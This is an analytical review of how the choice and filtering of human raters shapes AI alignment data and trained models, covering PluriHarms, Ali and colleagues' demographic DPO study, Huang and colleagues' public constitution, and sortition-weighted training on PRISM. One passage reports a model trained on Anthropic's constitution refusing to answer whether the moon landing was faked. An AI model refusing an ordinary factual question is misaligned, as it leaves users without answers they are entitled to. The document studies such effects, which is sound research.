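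To test the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. These counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, which may be where the headline figure comes from. Removing half of the raters at random would also have changed some verdicts, especially since *PluriHarms* deliberately contains many borderline requests.

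The measure of inconsistency is open to a more serious objection. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, it is

(variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (variance expected from random sets of the same rater's scores).

A low ratio means that the rater gave similar scores to requests on the same theme, but those requests can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who sensibly gives a low score to a question about preventing self-harm and a high score to a request for self-harm methods raises her ratio, while one who condemns anything that mentions self-harm looks perfectly consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. If so, a developer who filtered by this ratio would remove some of the most discerning raters.

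### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

Filtering improves the data when the people it removes are answering at random. Suppose that 62% of adults approve a statement, but 20% of the panel click without reading. The clickers will approve about half the time, so the panel's expected result is

0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 50% = 59.6%.

The statement would narrowly miss a threshold of 60% because of answers that mean nothing. Removing the clickers would correct this.

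Excluding undecided people, however, can make a panel less representative. Suppose that 70% of adults have a firm opinion, and 65% of them approve. The other 30% waver, and over repeated questioning they approve 40% of the time. Average approval is then 57.5%, but a panel without the waverers would report 65%. The statement would pass because the laboratory had left out the undecided part of the public. Doubt about a hard question can also be reasonable, and the experts who rated business proposals changed many of their own scores after three months.

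Filtering out inconsistent raters can therefore make a panel unrepresentative again, and the usual checks might not detect it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and the other recorded traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. A panel could lose its less consistent half and still come close to its quotas, even though its average judgment had become stricter. Losing half its members would also raise its margin of error from about 10 points to 14. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't yet know whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

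It is better to start by finding out why the answers vary. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between, for 15 to 20 repeats per person. The laboratory would then repeat 16 of its 200 statements. If many people change their answers to the same statement, the laboratory should probably rewrite it or let the panel discuss it. If one person changes his answers to nearly everything, including questions with an obvious answer, he is probably not paying attention.

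The laboratory can reasonably exclude a rater who fails the attention checks, under a rule it fixed before seeing the results. It should keep people who pass the checks but waver on contested statements, and offer them a "don't know" option. Consistent ratings can also be invalid. A rater who always takes "harmful" to mean "offensive" will pass every repeat test without answering the question the laboratory asked.

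### What a developer should publish

Outsiders can make these checks only if the developer releases enough information. Saakyan and colleagues found 1,062 candidate records in their search for safety datasets, but only eight datasets qualified by reporting both demographic traits and where the raters came from. Detailed records can make individual raters identifiable, so a developer may have to merge small categories or give full access only to an independent auditor. It should at least publish:

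- the target population, how it recruited people, and how many it invited, accepted, selected and kept to the end;
- the quotas, the selection method and the panel's make-up, including important combinations of traits;
- the number of people who rated each statement, in total and from each group it reports on;
- the results with and without weights, the effective sample size and the margins of error;
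- how the raters' answers to a few standard survey questions compare with the population's;
- how often raters changed their answers to repeated statements;
- the rules for excluding raters, how many people they removed, and the results with those people included.

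## How the choice of raters changes the trained model

An unrepresentative panel matters to users only if its ratings change how the model behaves. Suppose women score every answer one point higher for toxicity than men do, but both groups rank the answers in the same order. They would then choose the same answer from any pair, so their preference data would train the same model. Training can therefore remove some differences between raters, and finding out which ones remain requires an experiment.

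### Ratings by gender, politics and ethnicity

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of raters before and after model training. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five of an uncensored chatbot's answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. To get varied answers, the researchers sometimes told the chatbot to reply in character, for example as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

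They then compared the groups with a statistical model that holds the other recorded traits constant and gives its results as odds ratios. The odds of agreement are the share of people who agree divided by the share who don't. An odds ratio of 0.82 means one group's odds are 82% of the other's. The table's last column converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming 40% of the comparison group agree.

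| Raters | Comparison group | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Agreement, if 40% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black | White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
| Black | White | Sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
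| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

The paper describes the first row as men rating answers 18% less toxic than women did. In this example the gap is about 5 percentage points, so the 18% figure makes it sound larger than it is. The gaps are still probably real, because seven of the 70 differences the researchers tested passed a test that chance alone would pass about 1% of the time.

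### What training kept of these differences

Ali and colleagues trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) and gave each group in a comparison the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. The share of emotionally aware answers was 4.9 percentage points higher with training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

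This last result seems odd because Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers than White participants had. Generous raters reject fewer answers, which may have left the model with fewer examples of answers to avoid. GPT-4o-mini may also score emotional awareness more like the White participants did. Two human experts agreed with 85% of its scores on a sample of 50 answers, but nobody asked Black participants to score the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups' ratings lead to different models, but it doesn't show that White raters produce a better one.

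The gaps might also be different with other raters. All seven models learned from the same participants, so their agreement doesn't show that another sample of men and women would produce the same difference. Only 138 participants were Black, and they gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Splitting the women at random into two groups and training a model on each group's ratings would have shown how much two models differ by chance.

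The experiment also compares panels made up entirely of one group, while real panels are much more balanced. If the effect is proportional to a group's share, a panel with 60% women instead of 50% would lower the toxicity score by 0.0035, a difference a developer would hardly notice in the finished model.

### Rating scales and majority votes

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and changed how training used their ratings. The table compares the effects on toxicity.

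| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or yes/no answers | 0.044 |
| Every rating or a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, another training algorithm | 0.139 |

On this measure, each technical choice made more difference than the raters' gender. However, participants used only the five-point scale. The researchers made the yes/no version by merging categories and dropping neutral answers, so it also contained less data.

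The result for majority voting needs even more caution. Each answer had about three raters on average, so often no score on the five-point scale would have had a majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may explain why majority voting lowered toxicity by 0.158, hardly more than using one randomly chosen rating per answer (0.146). Averaging the ratings also leaves only one score per answer, but it lowered toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating (0.242). Discarding information about how strongly people objected seems to hurt most. A majority vote might work much better with thirty raters per answer.

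Keeping only the answers on which every rater agreed lowered toxicity by just 0.039. It also threw away most of the data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers.

The table may also understate how much the choice of raters matters. A finer scale mainly pushes the model further in the direction the raters already favour, while changing the raters can change that direction. Almost everybody wants less toxicity, but raters may want opposite things on whether an AI should alert the police, and no rating scale can resolve that disagreement.

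### A constitution from the public

In 2023 Huang and colleagues trained one model on principles from the public and another on the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. This changed who supplied the constitution rather than who compared the answers. To their knowledge, no earlier language model had been trained on principles collected from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which its tools didn't cover. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. To judge familiarity, they asked whether people had read news articles about it or discussed it with family and friends. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public. The sample is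 better evidence about Americans who had heard of the technology than about all adults.

Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements, or all that were available, before adding any. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275, mainly by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive remarks. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything, so no version of the police statement could enter the constitution. The remaining statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each, which gives a margin of error of around 8 points.

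Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted and calculated a consensus score for each statement:

consensus score = the product, over the groups, of the estimated share of each group that agrees.

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. The rule protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also leaves out most of the questions on which people disagree.

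The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction to "choose the response that" has a certain quality, which produced a list of 75 principles. About half of the list's concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution, which drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

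### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained the two models the same way except for the constitution. The models scored almost the same on most tests. The last two rows of the table use Elo ratings, which are based on human raters' choices between the models' answers.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
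| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Only the difference in harmlessness is statistically significant, and barely so. A gap of 22 Elo points means raters would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The paper labels this row both "harmfulness" and "harmlessness", but its discussion treats the higher score as better.

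The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the information given can't settle a question. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

On political questions, the public's model matched Americans' opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for an impartial AI, which wouldn't answer political questions the way members of the public do. Checking whether a model shares a panel's opinions is therefore a poor way to judge whether its developer followed the panel's wishes.

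The public's model answered questions of fact more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers wrote such questions to bring out differences between the models, so this example doesn't show how often they differ in ordinary use.

This is good evidence that changing the constitution can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence about the effect of who wrote the constitution, because the two lists of principles also differed in form. Anthropic's list repeated some ideas (the word "harmless" appeared six times), while the public's list had no duplicates. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how well the model followed each principle. According to *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, nobody had yet measured this for models trained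 on a constitution.

### The PRISM ratings

Sana and colleagues returned to comparisons between answers and tested whether selecting raters by sortition improves a model. They used the dataset introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains 68,371 scored answers from 8,011 conversations with language models. Unusually, it links every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it.

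The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking raters from 75 countries through Prolific. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a study that reuses the data, participants first described themselves, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then talked to several models and scored the answers. The model whose first answer scored highest continued the conversation, and the participant chose between two of its answers at each turn. The dataset includes British and American samples of 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

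After removing incomplete records, Sana and colleagues had 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters.

### Hard Panel and Soft Panel training

The first method, Hard Panel, draws one panel by lottery under quotas and trains the model only on that panel's comparisons. The second, Soft Panel, uses every rater's comparisons but weights each rater by their probability of being selected in the same lottery. Both methods use LEXIMIN to set the selection probabilities.

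The laboratory's pool of 400 volunteers included 240 graduates. Each graduate had a 14.6% chance of selection, and each non-graduate had a 40.6% chance. Hard Panel training would use 100 people, 35 of them graduates. Soft Panel training would use all 400 and weight each person by their chance of selection, so a non-graduate would count about 2.8 times as much as a graduate. Graduates would together have 35% of the weight (240 × 0.146 = 35 out of 100), the same share as in Hard Panel training.

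The two methods are equal on average. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let N(i) be the number of comparisons that rater i made. The rater's average DPO loss is

L(i, θ) = (1 / N(i)) × the sum of the losses on rater i's comparisons.

For a panel of k people, the Hard Panel loss is

(1/k) × the sum of L(i, θ) over the panel's members.

Now let a(i) be 1 if rater i is on the panel and 0 otherwise. The same loss becomes

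(1/k) × the sum over the whole pool of a(i) × L(i, θ).

If the lottery took place many times, a(i) would average π(i), the rater's selection probability. The expected Hard Panel loss is therefore

(1/k) × the sum over the whole pool of π(i) × L(i, θ).

The Soft Panel loss is a weighted average with the selection probabilities as weights:

[the sum of π(i) × L(i, θ)] / [the sum of π(i)].

The selection probabilities add up to k, the number of seats, so the two expressions are identical.

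This equality holds for a given model when averaged over all possible draws. Any one panel may train a different model than Soft Panel does, because its members may be unusual for their groups. In the experiment, the program rescaled the weights within each small batch of training data, so the Soft Panel loss only approximated the formula.

### The experiment and its results

For the Hard Panel, Sana and colleagues drew 145 raters under American quotas on seven traits, and no group's share was more than 4.4 percentage points from its target. They trained separate models on data from this panel, the full pool, and 230 raters from PRISM's American sample. They started from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had not been trained as chatbots, and trained each for 3,538 steps. That was two passes through the full pool's data and about 20 through the much smaller Hard Panel's.

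The test used the public's 75 principles from Huang's experiment. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all. It then ranked the answers of the four trained models and the untrained one five times per question, with the answers shown in a different random order each time.

The scores in the table are the average number of competing answers that a model's answer beat, out of four.

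| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes | Score, 1B | Score, 3B | Score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| American sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The rater groups ranked in the same order at every model size, and the Hard Panel's lead over the American sample grew as the models got larger. With the largest model, the Hard Panel beat the full pool in 61.8% of direct comparisons and the American sample in 57.6%. The Soft Panel beat the full pool in 52.0%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. Six ways of combining the rankings generally gave the same order, but their agreement adds little evidence because they all used the same judgments.

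### What could explain the Hard Panel's lead

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters shift a model towards the values of the public they represent. Soft Panel is the fairest test of this because it uses the same comparisons as the full pool and changes only the weights. It did two percentage points better than chance. This small advantage is consistent with the evidence that demographic traits explain little of how people rate.

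Even those two points may have another cause. The paper describes averaging the losses within each rater for Hard Panel and Soft Panel but leaving the full pool unweighted, so full-pool training apparently gave more influence to people who made more comparisons. Soft Panel may have done better partly because it treated raters equally, whatever their demographic traits. Training a full-pool model with the same averaging would show whether it did.

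Hard Panel and Soft Panel have equal expected losses, so average representativeness cannot explain why Hard Panel did so much better. Soft Panel did not have too few people either. Its effective sample size is at least 145, the size of the Hard Panel, because no selection probability can exceed 1.

Sana and colleagues suggest that the lead over the American sample arose because LEXIMIN gives people with rare combinations of traits a fair chance of selection and treats people with the same traits alike. But Soft Panel, which used the same probabilities, finished behind the American sample. It should have finished ahead if these properties were the main cause.

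A simpler possibility is that the lead came from luck. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, and its 145 members may have happened to prefer answers that score well on the test. The margins of error account for variation between questions but not between panels. Training a separate model on each of ten panels from the same lottery would show whether the lead is typical.

Repetition may also have helped. Models trained on fewer comparisons went through each one more often and did better. Training on the smaller datasets also changed the models' parameters more. To check whether this explained the results, Sana and colleagues retrained the models with fewer rounds so that their parameters changed by similar amounts, and the models ranked in the same order. But the Hard Panel model still went through its data about 12 times, compared with two for the full-pool model. None of the five models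 was trained on data from 145 raters chosen at random from the pool, without quotas, which would have separated the effect of the quotas from the effect of a small dataset.

The panel's make-up is another reason for doubt. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, while 27 were in Britain and 62 elsewhere. Yet a model trained on their ratings fitted an American constitution better than one trained on Americans' ratings. Matching seven traits may matter more than living in the country. But if cultural background affects ratings, as Saakyan and colleagues found, the panel should have been at a disadvantage.

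The test is poorly suited to showing whose values a model learned. Huang's consensus rule had kept mostly principles that almost any panel would support, such as being respectful and easy to understand. The Hard Panel model may simply have written clearer answers.

A language model, GPT-5.2, also judged every answer. Its repeated rankings mostly agreed with one another, but Americans might have ranked the answers differently. It only slightly preferred long answers, which won 53.7% of the time, so length doesn't explain the result. A random sample of Americans could judge a few hundred of the answers to check the model's rankings.

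A later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds another preference dataset, tests other panel sizes, and reports that the benefit of sortition depends on the dataset. Hard Panel gave the strongest result on PRISM, but Soft Panel was more competitive where drawing a panel meant discarding much better data. A laboratory that already has ratings from a large pool would therefore be wise to try weighting them before discarding most of them.

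### Experts against a random panel

None of these experiments compares a model trained on experts' ratings with the same model trained on a random panel's. Ali and colleagues ask how developers should balance the two kinds of ratings, but in their study experts only helped check the automatic scores. Huang's comparison of the public with a developer comes closest, but the developer's constitution did not come from a panel of experts rating statements.

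To fill this gap, a laboratory could have physicians and randomly selected adults compare the same answers to medical questions. Both panels should have the same number of members and comparisons, and training should average the losses within each rater. The workload could be modest, since the members of Sana's Hard Panel made about 40 comparisons each. The laboratory would need several panels of each kind to tell whether a difference between the models came from expertise or from the particular people recruited.

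The experiment would also need separate tests for facts and values. The laboratory could check the models' answers about doses against clinical guidelines to see which model makes fewer mistakes. It could then ask both physicians and a new random sample of adults to judge the models' decisions about when to refuse to answer. If each group preferred the model trained on people like itself, the experiment would show that the choice of panel matters, but not which panel the developer should follow.
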